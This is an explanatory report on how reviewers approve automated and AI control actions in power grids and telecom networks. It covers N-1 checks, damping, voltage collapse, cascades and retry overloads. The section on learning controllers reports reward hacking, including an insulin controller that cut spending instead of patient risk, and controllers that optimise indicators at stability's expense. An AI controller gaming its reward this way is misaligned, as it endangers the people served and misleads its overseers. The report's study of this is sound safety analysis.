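# Review criteria for approving automated control actions in critical infrastructure

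## What does it mean to approve an automated control action?

Electric grids, telecommunication networks, water systems and pipelines depend on constant commands. A control action is a command that changes the state or settings of the infrastructure, such as one to open a power line, raise a generator's output or reroute data traffic. These commands travel through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. People in control rooms issue many of them, and simple automatic devices have issued others for decades. In the 2020s some operators began to use AI systems to propose control actions, and a few now let them carry the actions out.

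Approval is the decision to let a proposed action go ahead. The reviewer is the person or program that makes this decision. A gate is an automated reviewer that releases or blocks each action before it reaches the equipment. Approval is difficult mainly because infrastructure is connected. Opening one power line changes the flow on others, sometimes hundreds of kilometers away, and also changes the effect of the next fault. So a reviewer has to judge what state the whole system will be in after the action, as well as whether the action solves the original problem.

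### One request from start to finish

A small invented grid illustrates the steps. A city in the south draws 600 megawatts (MW) from generators in the north over three parallel lines, A, B and C. The lines have the same impedance, so each carries 200 MW. Lines A and B can each carry up to 700 MW, but line C is older and can carry only 180 MW.

The control center's computers calculate the state estimate, the best picture of the system's present condition, from meter readings and records of which switches are open. An AI system reads the estimate and flags line C at 111 percent of its operating limit. Persistent overloads can cause a line to disconnect, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes, so waiting is a poor option. The AI system proposes to disconnect line C and let lines A and B carry all the power.

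Operators have good reason to like this sort of remedy because switching costs almost nothing. The usual alternative is redispatch, in which the grid company pays some generators to produce less and others to produce more. Managing congestion cost Germany €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026).

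The reviewer now tries the action on a network twin, a computer model of the current network that predicts what an action would do. With C open, A and B carry 300 MW each, 43 percent of their limits. That settles the present moment. The next check is the N-1 criterion, the rule that the system must stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. For each line $e$, the reviewer calculates the flow $f_e^{(o)}$ that would follow each outage $o$ on a list $\mathcal{O}$, takes the largest, and compares it with the line's limit $\bar{f}_e$:

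$$\max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} |f_e^{(o)}| \leq \bar{f}_e$$

If either A or B fails while C is open, the other carries all 600 MW, which is 86 percent of its limit, so the proposal passes.

The action has not yet passed a check of stability, the ability of a system to return to an acceptable operating state after a disturbance. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defines grid stability as holding voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes such as the outage of a large generator. A line can stay cool enough while the voltage at its far end sags, or while the generators behind it fall out of step with the rest of the grid. The N-1 calculation above covers only steady flows, so a reviewer needs further studies to assess stability.

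If those come out well too, the reviewer approves, the control center sends the command, and a circuit breaker in the substation opens. The last step is to check the next state estimate, which should show about 300 MW on each remaining line. If it shows 420 MW on one and 180 MW on the other, the twin was wrong somewhere (perhaps a record lists a closed switch as open), and other approvals that relied on it need to be reviewed again.

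The tool that Westerbeck and colleagues built at Elia Group, a grid company in Brussels, comes close to this sequence, though it uses forecast grid conditions instead of live ones. It screens tens of thousands of switching configurations per second with a simplified linear model of power flow. It discards any line opening that would split the grid into islands, either at once or after a single outage. Configurations must then pass a slower, full calculation, which the team calls a "quality gate," before operators see them.

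That gate checks steady flows after outages but skips short-circuit and dynamic stability calculations, which would take too long. Operators must add those where they think it necessary. The optimizer also treats line limits as soft, so a configuration can go forward with some overloads remaining, which redispatch is supposed to clear afterwards. "Approved" therefore means that the operator receives a cheaper starting point, which may not be secure until any necessary calculations and redispatch are done.

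When a large language model proposes the action, it also helps to separate the model's work from the calculations and checks. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, argue that the model should interpret the request and choose the tools, a trusted solver should compute every physical quantity, and a verification gate should check the result before an operator sees it. They reason that a language model writes a wrong line loading as fluently as a right one, and an operator cannot tell them apart without running the solver again.

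### Three things a reviewer can approve

The reviewer in the example approved only the opening of line C at three o'clock, in the grid's state at that time. The same command would fail review at seven if evening demand had raised the city's draw to 800 MW. Lines A and B would then carry 400 MW each, 57 percent of their limits, and a display of present loadings would show no problem. But the loss of A would put all 800 MW on B, 114 percent of its limit. If B then disconnected, the city would lose power. This would be a very short cascading failure, a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely.

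An engineer could instead approve a rule. For example, software may open line C whenever A and B are both in service and the city draws less than 650 MW, and it must close C again above that level. The rule defines an operating envelope, which is the range of actions and conditions within which an automated system may act without case-by-case approval. Grids have long used a narrow form of this called a remedial action scheme, a pre-approved automatic control that changes the grid when it detects specified conditions. Approving an envelope takes more evidence than approving one action because the reviewer must vouch for every state inside the boundary, including states in which other automatic controls are acting at the same time. The envelope also needs a defined procedure for ending autonomous operation. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes an October 2026 hackathon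 in Dallas where the winning team demonstrated such a procedure on a simulated telecom network. Its software stopped autonomous operations that breached preset limits and passed the decision to a human.

A reviewer can also approve the controller itself before anyone installs it, after examining the software, its training data, its permissions and its behavior across many test cases. The TM Forum, a telecom industry body, announced a certification of this kind in October 2026, with ten telecom companies as founding members. Guy Lupo, the TM Forum's head of trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." Level 4 is the second-highest level on the industry's scale of network autonomy. In a survey by the TM Forum and IBM, 72 percent of communication providers believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, but only 14 percent could produce evidence for it.

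None of these approvals can replace the others. A certified controller can still propose a bad switching action if it works from a stale state estimate. A thousand sound approvals of single actions provide some evidence about the controller, but much weaker evidence about next month's version of it. An envelope written for three lines stops being valid when a crew takes line B out for maintenance, unless it already covers that condition.

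### How much time there is to review

Which of these approvals is even possible depends largely on how fast the action has to happen.

| Time available | Typical control on a grid | Who can review |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection: relays detect a short circuit and open breakers | Nobody at the time; engineers approve the settings beforehand |
| Seconds | Frequency control: generators and batteries adjust their output | Programs, inside an approved envelope |
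| Minutes | Dispatch, activation of reserves, switching to relieve an overload | A gate, and a person if the proposal comes early enough |
| Hours or days | Planned outages, next-day switching plans | Several people, with full studies |

Autonomous protection, among the fastest controls in the table, leaves no time for a person to approve each trip. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, use it as their example of a high-consequence action. They suggest that such actions may need fallback and manual modes, while low-consequence ones tolerate more automation. For protection, a manual mode probably means that a person can switch off the AI function and that a conventional relay is in place as a backup.

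When decisions must be made within minutes, human review is possible, but time is tight. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, German planners typically spend about 45 minutes finding switching measures by hand, and Belgian operators try to finish in under 30. Westerbeck and colleagues therefore gave their tool at most 15 minutes to load, optimize and validate a case. That leaves people roughly half an hour in Germany and a quarter of an hour in Belgium to compare the proposals and run any stability studies the tool skipped. Real-time overloads allow even less time. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) points out that corrective actions must come before the disruption spreads, which leaves little time even for the computer.

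Operators can wait longer for recommendations when they plan a day ahead. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, runs its security analysis the evening before, and *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, reports that operators there accept a wait of about an hour. The tool covers nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. It narrows the options to some 20 to 30 switching schedules per day, recalculates them with the simulator TenneT already uses in operations, and leaves the choice to the operator, who may know things the computation did not include.

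Time pressure can also turn an advisory system into one that acts on its own. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, first built its AI tool to advise operators on control energy, the reserve power that evens out gaps between planned and actual generation and consumption. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took so long to use, and at one stage the company brought interns into the control center to increase its use. According to Swissgrid (2026), the teams then turned the tool into an autopilot that activates the reserves itself.

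### Where AI may act today, and where it only advises

The Swiss autopilot is the clearest case of AI authority in a power system. It went into production use between January and May 2025. It forecasts the coming imbalance, selects the cheapest suitable offers and activates them without asking operators first. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results afterwards. Its authority is narrow. Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, describes a choice between two kinds of reserve, with the faster, automatic one held back for critical situations. The page also describes the system's successful use "as a pilot application," so the distinction between a pilot and a running system is not always clear.

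The evidence suggests that automated tools for switching lines are used to give advice. Planners at two European grid operators were evaluating Elia Group's tool in May 2026, and TenneT's tool makes recommendations. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed and operational tools for optimizing network configuration. But NESO found no product that handled thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. Existing products were still in test environments or gave limited control-room support. *Transmission Topology Optimization* (2026), a reference page from Idaho National Laboratory, rates the same class of software 9 out of 9 for technological readiness. The two assessments may be compatible, if software can be ready to recommend switching actions long before it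 is ready to approve them.

Texas has been more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, listed forecasting tools among its current uses, along with a detector for pricing anomalies that was still in development. It listed real-time decision support for operators as a potential use. CSIS cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 23 percent of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations, a category that includes load forecasting. Operators in those surveys preferred to keep software in advisory roles.

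Telecommunications has gone further. Since November 2025, Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) has listed as live agents that search public sources for upcoming events, estimate whether nearby antennas can cope, and then reallocate network resources or change configurations themselves. The company says this has cut work that took about an hour to minutes. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon already runs one application that removes manual intervention from handovers between radio technologies in its fixed wireless service, and plans to roll out the underlying controller nationwide. RCR Wireless' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026) describes an assistant that advises the German operator's engineers on faults, while separate AI systems adjust network resources to demand and have cut the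 antenna network's electricity costs by around 10 percent.

It is harder to say how typical these companies are. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Ai, gli agenti nelle reti, ecco le telco pioniere* reports a study of 50 telecom operators by the analyst firm TeckNexus Intelligence. At 54 percent of them, people still carry out what the agents recommend, while at 42 percent, agents complete routine tasks alone and people handle exceptions. The study also counts customer service and back-office agents, so the 42 percent does not measure agents' authority over network equipment.

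In offshore oil and gas, the best-documented example is Yggdrasil, a group of Norwegian fields that Aker BP intends to bring into production in 2027. The plan includes remotely operated platforms and eventually a "one-button" start-up, according to a vice president of the supplier Siemens Energy writing in POWER Magazine. Aker BP plans to add AI later, and the vice president calls full autonomy a long-term vision. For power and water plants, Emerson (2026) announced five agents in July that diagnose faults and recommend actions while operators keep command. The announcement is a vendor's description of a product being released in phases, and it contains no record of use.

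Much of the public activity in the United States is at an even earlier stage. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing AI support for grid operators in the laboratory's own operations center, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Any list of such projects is probably incomplete, since utilities have had little reason to publish one. New York's regulator voted on September 17, 2026 to make the state's utilities report their AI use twice a year. Officials told WXXI News that the order is one of the first of its kind in the country (*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026).

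## How can performance indicators improve while a system becomes less stable?

Operators mostly judge the tools described above by what they improve, such as the cost of redispatch, the time a job takes or the electricity the antennas use. These are performance indicators, measured quantities used to judge how well a system runs, as are line loading, voltage and data delay. Reviewers need them because there is no reason to approve an action that improves nothing. But stability concerns how the system would respond to a disturbance that has not happened yet, so the indicators can be excellent even when the next disturbance would bring the system down.

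### Four gaps between an indicator and stability

An indicator usually measures the current level of something and gives little information about the stability margin, which is how much further conditions can worsen before the system loses stability. Line loadings had a similar weakness in the invented three-line grid. They looked safe in the evening, even though losing one line would have overloaded the other.

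Many indicators are also averages over places or over time. If half of a grid runs slightly fast while the other half runs slightly slow, the average frequency is normal. A network controller can have an excellent monthly average even if it failed badly for ten minutes.

One indicator can also improve while another gets worse. In Open RAN, a design for mobile networks that lets programs from different suppliers control the same radio equipment, each control program (called an xApp) has its own objective. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes how an action by one xApp can degrade the indicator that another is meant to improve. Some of these conflicts are easy to find. For example, if two xApps set the same antenna's transmit power, a list of the settings each one controls would reveal the conflict. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*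 (2026) also describes a kind that is harder to find, in which the changed setting has no known link to the indicator that gets worse.

Indicators can also understate an existing conflict. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) tested an energy-saving xApp and a throughput-raising xApp on Colosseum, a wireless network emulator. When the two ran separately, they allocated very different amounts of radio capacity, but throughput and queue lengths differed less. A reviewer who compared only those two indicators would have underestimated how strongly the xApps would conflict when run together.

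Finally, an indicator may respond too late. Monitoring that waits for an indicator to cross a threshold detects a conflict between xApps only after the impact, according to *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*. Grid control rooms have a related problem. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a note that two Spanish utilities paid for, points out that automated security studies often run every 5 or 10 minutes, so operators who switch equipment quickly can act before new results are ready.

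### A faster correction that makes things worse

A small delay is enough to make a strong correction dangerous. Let $x(t)$ be an error at step $t$, for example the excess length of a data queue, scaled so that it starts at 1. A controller corrects the error at every step, but its measurement is one step old:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-1)$$

The gain $k$ sets how strongly the controller corrects the error. With $k = 0.6$ and both past values at 1, the next error is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, a reduction of 60 percent. Suppose a second team installs an identical controller on the same queue. Both controllers act on the same old measurement, so their combined gain is $k = 1.2$ and the next error is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$. The error has changed sign, but it is 80 percent smaller than it was at the start.

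| Step | One controller, $k = 0.6$ | Two controllers, $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −0.44 | −1.16 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.52 |
| 5 | −0.06 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.17 | −1.01 |
| 8 | 0.09 | −2.55 |
| 11 | −0.06 | 3.33 |

At step 1 the pair still responds to the original error of 1, even though that error is almost gone. It pushes the queue far past its target, then corrects too late and too hard. A review based on the first step would approve the pair despite its instability, because it scores 80 percent and the alternative scores 60.

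The limit on $k$ comes from trying a solution of the form $x(t) = \lambda^t$, which gives

$$\lambda^2 - \lambda + k = 0$$

For $k$ above 0.25, the two roots are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{k}$, and the swings are multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$ at every step. With one controller this factor is 0.77 and the swings die out, but with two it is 1.095 and they grow by nearly 10 percent per step. For $k$ between 0 and 0.25, both roots lie between 0 and 1, and the error fades without swinging. The system is therefore stable only for $k$ between 0 and 1.

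The first-step score is a particularly bad guide here. The error after one step is $|1-k|$, which is smallest at $k = 1$, the edge of instability. With that gain, the error falls to zero at step 1 and then swings between 1 and −1 forever. The gain with the fastest eventual decay, 0.25, removes only a quarter of the error in the first step.

Watching one more step would have been enough here, because the second value is $1 - 2k$, which is larger than 1 in magnitude whenever $k$ exceeds 1. Longer delays need longer tests, because if the measurement were ten steps old, the error would fall steadily for about ten steps before anything looked wrong.

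The arithmetic applies to any infrastructure where several controllers act on old measurements of the same quantity. One way to avoid the problem is to run the controllers at different speeds. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes such a system at the telecom supplier Ericsson. A fast controller makes the real-time decisions, sometimes in under a millisecond. An optimizer adjusts that controller at most once every few hundred milliseconds, and a language-model agent revises the goals over seconds to minutes or longer, so that the slower parts do not disturb the fast loop.

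### Swings that cancel in the average

On a power grid, the generators in one region can swing against those in another, each region speeding up as the other slows down. These inter-area oscillations are normal as long as they die away. To find out whether they will, engineers take a model of the grid near its present state and calculate its natural modes of oscillation. Each mode has a growth rate $\sigma$, negative if the swing decays, and an angular frequency $\omega$. The damping ratio combines them:

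$$\zeta = \frac{-\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \omega^2}}$$

Suppose that two regions of equal size swing against each other at 0.15 hertz, about one swing every seven seconds, so that $\omega = 0.94$ radians per second. With all lines in service, $\sigma$ is −0.1 per second and the damping ratio is 10.6 percent. An operator then opens a line between the regions, which takes $\sigma$ to −0.005 and the ratio to 0.5 percent. (The opening would also slow the swing a little, which the example ignores.)

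A disturbance now pushes the northern frequency up by 70 millihertz (mHz) and the southern frequency down by the same amount. After a minute, the swing is still 52 mHz with the line open, compared with 0.2 mHz if the line were in service, and the next disturbance can add to it. In both cases the average of the two frequencies stays at exactly 50 hertz, so a display of average frequency would not show the swing.

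Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Shaping Control for Oscillation Damping in Weakly-Connected Power Network*, found the same effect in a simulated grid with nine buses (connection points). They made it 20 times harder for power to pass through two lines, which left two weakly linked areas, and added controllers tuned to the system's average frequency. After a sudden power imbalance, the average frequency settled smoothly without dipping below its final value, but the frequencies of the two areas kept oscillating against each other.

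An event similar to the invented case happened in Europe on December 1, 2016. Spain was exporting 2,250 MW to France, and operators had split the connections inside a French substation, Mouguerre, so that losing one large line would not overload a smaller one. The large line then disconnected unexpectedly. Because the substation was split, this cut the whole western link between the two countries, and the power had to take a longer path.

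Undamped frequency swings at 0.15 hertz followed. They reached 140 millihertz from peak to peak in Spain and Portugal, where the frequency moved in the opposite direction to that in the rest of the continent. The Spanish and French operators cut the scheduled exports to 1,000 MW, and the swings died out about five minutes after they began. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, describes the event in *Analysis of CE Inter-Area Oscillations of 1st December 2016* (2017).

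The split at Mouguerre was a sensible precaution under the N-1 criterion as applied to line loading, but it also contributed to the loss of a whole corridor after one line was lost. ENTSO-E concluded that N-1 power flow calculations might no longer be enough for secure operation, and that operators might need to assess dynamic behavior close to real time.

Opening a line can make a grid more stable. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) compares a nine-bus grid with all lines closed against eight versions with a line open. Five of the openings increased the margin against small disturbances. Three others kept the generators in step after a simulated short circuit that made the complete grid unstable. So a reviewer has to calculate how each switching action affects stability, and has to do so for large disturbances as well as small ones.

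Load and power flow, as well as switching, affect a grid's stability. In simulations by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, damping ratios fell steadily as the grid came under more stress, and reducing the flow on lines between regions could restore them.

Grids need different amounts of damping. EPRI gives a damping ratio of 5 percent as good industry practice and estimates that the ratio was at or below 1 percent at several moments before the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025. Jiang and colleagues report that Western Power, an Australian grid company, requires a ratio of at least 10 percent and any swing to halve within five seconds. The invented grid would fail the five-second requirement even with all its lines in service, because a swing there takes 6.9 seconds to halve.

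The French transmission operator tracks poorly damped modes in real time and adjusts the flow between France and Spain when it needs more damping, according to *Operational experience with synchrophasor based oscillation monitoring at RTE France* (2026). Live measurements like these show the grid's current damping, but a reviewer needs a model to estimate what the damping would be after a proposed action. NERC, the North American reliability body, describes how to calculate modes from a real-time state estimate combined with data on how the generators behave in its *Recommended Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation Reference Document* (2021).

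### Normal voltage close to collapse

Voltage collapse has a different mechanism. A line delivers more power by carrying more current, but more current also means a larger voltage drop along the line. Beyond a certain current, the voltage drop reduces the power delivered by more than the extra current increases it. The power delivered at that point is the most the system can deliver, and the network equations have no solution for any higher amount. *Power System Voltage Stability Boundary* (2025) describes this lack of a solution as a key feature of voltage instability. If customers' equipment keeps trying to draw more power, the voltage keeps falling.

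The voltage stability margin is the increase in load that the system can take before it reaches this point, roughly as *Voltage Stability Assessment with Path-Coupled Load Growth and Corrective Generator Response* (2026) defines it. For a city fed from a source of voltage $E$ through a line of reactance $X$ (its opposition to alternating current), the largest possible load is

$$P_{\max} = \frac{E^2}{2X}$$

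Suppose the most power that can be delivered to a city is 1,000 MW. Without voltage support, the city's voltage is 95 percent of normal at a load of 600 MW, 85 percent at 900 MW and 71 percent at the limit. The falling voltage gives operators some warning that the load is nearing the limit.

Operators do not let the voltage fall that far. They connect capacitors, which supply reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Capacitors of size $B$ at the city raise its voltage and also raise the limit:

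$$P_{\max} = \frac{E^2}{2X(1-BX)}$$

Suppose an automatic system connects just enough of them to hold the city at exactly normal voltage as its load grows.

| City's load | Capacitors connected | Voltage | Load at collapse | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 92 Mvar | 100% | 1,048 MW | 448 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 268 Mvar | 100% | 1,155 MW | 155 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 400 Mvar | 100% | 1,250 MW | 50 MW |
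| 1,400 MW | 572 Mvar | 100% | 1,400 MW | less than 1 MW |

(Mvar, or megavar, is the unit of reactive power. The margin assumes that the load grows before the system connects more capacitors.)

The city could not draw 1,200 MW without the capacitors, but they also remove the warning that a falling voltage would give. By the last row, the voltage is perfect, yet the smallest increase in load would cause collapse.

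The type of support makes a difference too. A capacitor's output falls with the square of the voltage, so it weakens just when the city needs it. Some devices can keep their output constant. For a wind plant on a weak connection, *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Pricing Static Voltage Stability Services* (2026) uses the condition

$$P^2 \leq \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{SCR}^2 + Q\,\mathrm{SCR}$$

where $Q$ is the reactive support and SCR, the short-circuit ratio, measures the strength of the connection relative to the size of the plant. The same algebra holds for a load. In the city's case SCR is 2, with power counted in units of 1,000 MW, and a constant 400 Mvar gives a limit of 1,342 MW. At a load of 1,200 MW, the city would have a margin of 142 MW with such a device and 50 MW with capacitors, at the same voltage and with the same reactive power flowing.

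When voltage is too high, operators connect reactors, which lower it by absorbing reactive power. This immediately shrinks the margin between the load and the limit at which voltage collapses. For example, if the source runs at 110 percent of nominal voltage, the voltage at a city drawing 600 MW is 106 percent. A reactor that brings the city back to 100 percent also lowers the collapse limit from 1,210 to 1,143 MW.

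*Assessment of the N-1 voltage security of a future Nordic energy system* (Kuhrmann, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect a serious study. The study simulated single failures on a model of the Nordic grid in 2050, under 18 demanding flow patterns, and counted the cases in which voltage ended up outside its limits. Automatic switching of capacitors and reactors reduced the share of these cases from 17.4 to 14.5 percent, from 4.1 to 1.6 percent, or from 2.7 to 1.1 percent, depending on the rules for wind and solar plants. With an unlimited supply of capacitors and reactors, the 1.1 percent fell to 0.4 percent.

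These figures are all based on voltages, and the study did not calculate the remaining margin to collapse. Kuhrmann and colleagues warn that automatic switching reduces this margin, so some of the cases they count as secure may be very close to collapse. They also assumed perfect central coordination, but real devices switch based on local measurements, so several neighbors could respond to the same low voltage and overshoot, like the two controllers on one queue. In weak parts of the simulated grid, a single standard-size capacitor was enough to turn a low voltage into a high one.

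Keeping voltage normal can also use up reserves. Generators can adjust their reactive power within moments of a fault, while capacitors and reactors work in steps and are generally slower. If generators already use that ability to hold the everyday voltage, less is left for an emergency. Even a voltage inside the operating limits may be close to the level at which generators disconnect. Before the Iberian blackout, the measures that damped the oscillations raised the voltage within its permitted range, according to the Expert Panel (2026) that investigated, and in Spain the top of that range was close to the disconnection level.

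### When a controller learns from the indicator

A human operator trying to improve an indicator usually considers other goals as well, but a learning controller is trained only to maximize a number called its reward. If that number is the indicator, training will search through thousands or millions of actions for ones that raise it, including ones that make the system less stable.

On the queue with delayed measurements, a controller trained on the first-step error would learn $k = 1$, the largest gain at which the swings do not grow. Training it on the squared error summed over the whole response would instead give a gain of about 0.47, which is safely stable. But if two teams each train a controller this way separately and install both, the total gain is 0.94, which is barely stable, and a third controller would make the swings grow. Measuring error over a longer period does not account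 for the combined effect of controllers trained separately.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, apply this to telecom indicators, which they call imperfect proxies for a network's purpose. They hope that agents built on language models will pursue the underlying goals directly. That may help, though they judge their own agents by latency and energy savings, which are also indicators.

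There are also clear cases in simulations from other fields. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an insulin treatment controller that was rewarded for keeping spending on insulin and hospital visits low. It learned to minimize that spending rather than the risk to the patient's health.

Adding a large penalty for disasters gives no hard guarantee against them, because standard methods maximize the expected reward, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026). Suppose an action earns 1 point each time and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout, which carries a penalty of 100,000 points. Its expected value is still 0.9 points, so by that measure the controller should take it. The controller may also never learn of the risk, since there is about a 61 percent chance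 that no blackout occurs in 500,000 training steps.

Evidence from data networks suggests that some controllers perform well on average but badly in rare cases. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) searched for realistic conditions in which learned controllers perform badly even though good performance is possible. They tested one controller each for video streaming, congestion control and balancing load between servers. In the worst conditions they found, the controllers performed 43 to 64 percent worse than established methods.

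The congestion controller Sage did well on standard tests. On a fast link that occasionally dropped packets, however, it cut its sending rate so sharply that it delivered 94 percent less data than a conventional controller. When Hè and colleagues retrained it on hard cases, it recovered only part of the loss and performed worse on ordinary traffic. They measured lost performance, which does not establish that any of these controllers made a network unstable.

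*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) measured both reward and stability for agents trained on a simulated nine-bus power grid. At each step an agent could switch a line, shift a generator's output, adjust a generator's voltage or do nothing. One group received a reward for keeping lines within their limits, now and after any single line outage, at low cost. The other group's reward also included the damping ratio of the least-damped mode. Everything else was the same. The team trained five agents of each kind and tested them on 500 new episodes of 20 steps with randomly changing loads, alongside a passive policy that acted only when there was an overload.

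Both groups almost always kept the lines within their limits. The worst average penalty for present overloads was 0.05 points per episode, or about one overload in 500 episodes. The two groups would have looked nearly the same on a display of line loadings, but the agents with the damping reward finished with clearly better damping.

On a common score that included damping, the agents trained without it averaged 51.2 to 53.0 points, and those trained with it averaged 56.6 to 58.9. The passive policy scored −7.2, mainly because it let one generator exceed its limits. If damping accounts for the whole difference in score between the two groups of agents, their damping differed by about 1.4 percentage points on average over an episode.

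The difference probably comes from how the agents were scored. Adjusting a generator's voltage improves damping, but each adjustment lowered the agent's score. Agents that weren't rewarded for damping had little reason to make these adjustments, and only the agents that were rewarded for it used voltage control.

The experiment shows that two controllers can have nearly identical records on line limits and differ in stability. It does not show that optimizing an indicator destroys stability, because the agents trained on line limits alone still ended with more damping, on average, than the passive policy. Their training did not target damping, so the improvement on this small grid was luck.

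In the best episode Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded, the damping-trained agent reached a damping ratio of 15.4 percent, against 7.8 percent for the passive policy, and swings after a sudden rise in load died out faster. They then simulated short circuits at the end points of 20 episodes and measured how long a fault could last before the generators fell out of step. In all 20, the grid tolerated longer faults under the damping-trained agent than under the passive policy. They did not run these tests on the agents trained on line limits alone, so how those agents would have performed is unknown.

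## How do separate actions and faults grow into a cascading failure?

Oscillations and voltage collapse can affect much of a grid at once, but large blackouts usually result from a cascading failure, or cascade, as Dobson, Carreras and colleagues explain in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007). Each step can look minor, so a reviewer who judges the steps one at a time may have no reason to object to any of them.

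### From one power line to the next

A cascade on a power grid can start with an ordinary fault, such as a short circuit from a power line through an untrimmed tree. Protection equipment disconnects the line. Customers still draw the same power, so the flow moves to other lines. If that pushes a second line over its limit, protection equipment disconnects it too, and the remaining lines must carry still more.

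Suppose a city draws 2,000 MW over five lines with the same impedance. One line can carry 480 MW, one 520 MW, and the other three 700 MW each. A tree then disables one of the 700 MW lines.

| Lines in service | Flow on each line | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 MW | All lines are within their limits |
| 4 | 500 MW | The 480 MW line disconnects |
| 3 | 667 MW | The 520 MW line disconnects |
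| 2 | 1,000 MW | Both remaining lines disconnect |

If the city drew less than 1,920 MW, it would lose only one line to the same fault. Above that level, it loses all five unless operators reduce the load before the overloaded lines disconnect.

An N-1 check would have flagged this case, but it can miss a cascade that two separate approvals make possible. Suppose the city draws only 1,400 MW, and two maintenance teams each ask to take a different 700 MW line out of service. Two reviewers work from the same state estimate, which shows five lines. Each finds that the remaining four would carry 350 MW apiece, or 467 MW apiece if another line failed, and approves the request. After both actions, three lines carry 467 MW each and no display shows an overload. But if any one of them failed, the other two would each have to carry 700 MW. At least one would disconnect, and the city would lose its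 whole supply.

Real cascades are less orderly. Dobson and colleagues list changes in voltage and frequency, protection devices that misoperate, and operators' own procedures among the ways that one failure leads to another. Nearly all of these interactions get stronger as the load on the grid increases. When a heavily loaded line fails, there is more power to redistribute, the other lines have less spare capacity to carry it, and operators have fewer options.

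The next failure in a cascade is often far from the previous one. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) studied 14 years of outage records from one North American utility. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came at least an hour after the previous outage, and as the start of a new generation within the same cascade if the gap was shorter than that but longer than a minute. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, 84 percent of which ended with the first generation.

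In the cascades that did spread, the next outage was on a neighboring line only 17 percent of the time. In 23 percent of cases the same line failed again, and in the other 60 percent the trouble appeared farther off. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and one in eight covered more than 400. So a reviewer who studies only the lines around a proposed switching action would miss most of the places where the next failure is likely to occur. (Dobson and colleagues grouped outages by time alone, so two distant lines that the same storm hit within an hour count as one cascade.)

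### Overloads that outlive their cause

Computing services have a further problem, because programs usually resend a request that gets no answer within a set time. Resending works well when a single message has gone missing, but when the service is slow because it has too much to do, the retries add to its load.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients send it 30 per step and retry any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The server recovered after one surge in demand, but after another it stayed overloaded permanently, even though demand had returned to 30.

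Suppose that demand doubles from 30 to 60 requests per step and the server can handle 35, so the queue grows by 25 per step. A three-step surge leaves 75 requests waiting. That is about two steps' work, so no client retries, and the server clears the queue over the next 15 steps. A ten-step surge leaves at least 250 requests waiting, which is more than seven steps' work. Every new request now waits longer than four steps, so its client sends it at least twice. Even after the surge ends, the normal 30 requests per step become at least 60, and the queue keeps growing. The server also spends much of its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.

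Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger starts an overload, and a sustaining effect such as retries keeps it going after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

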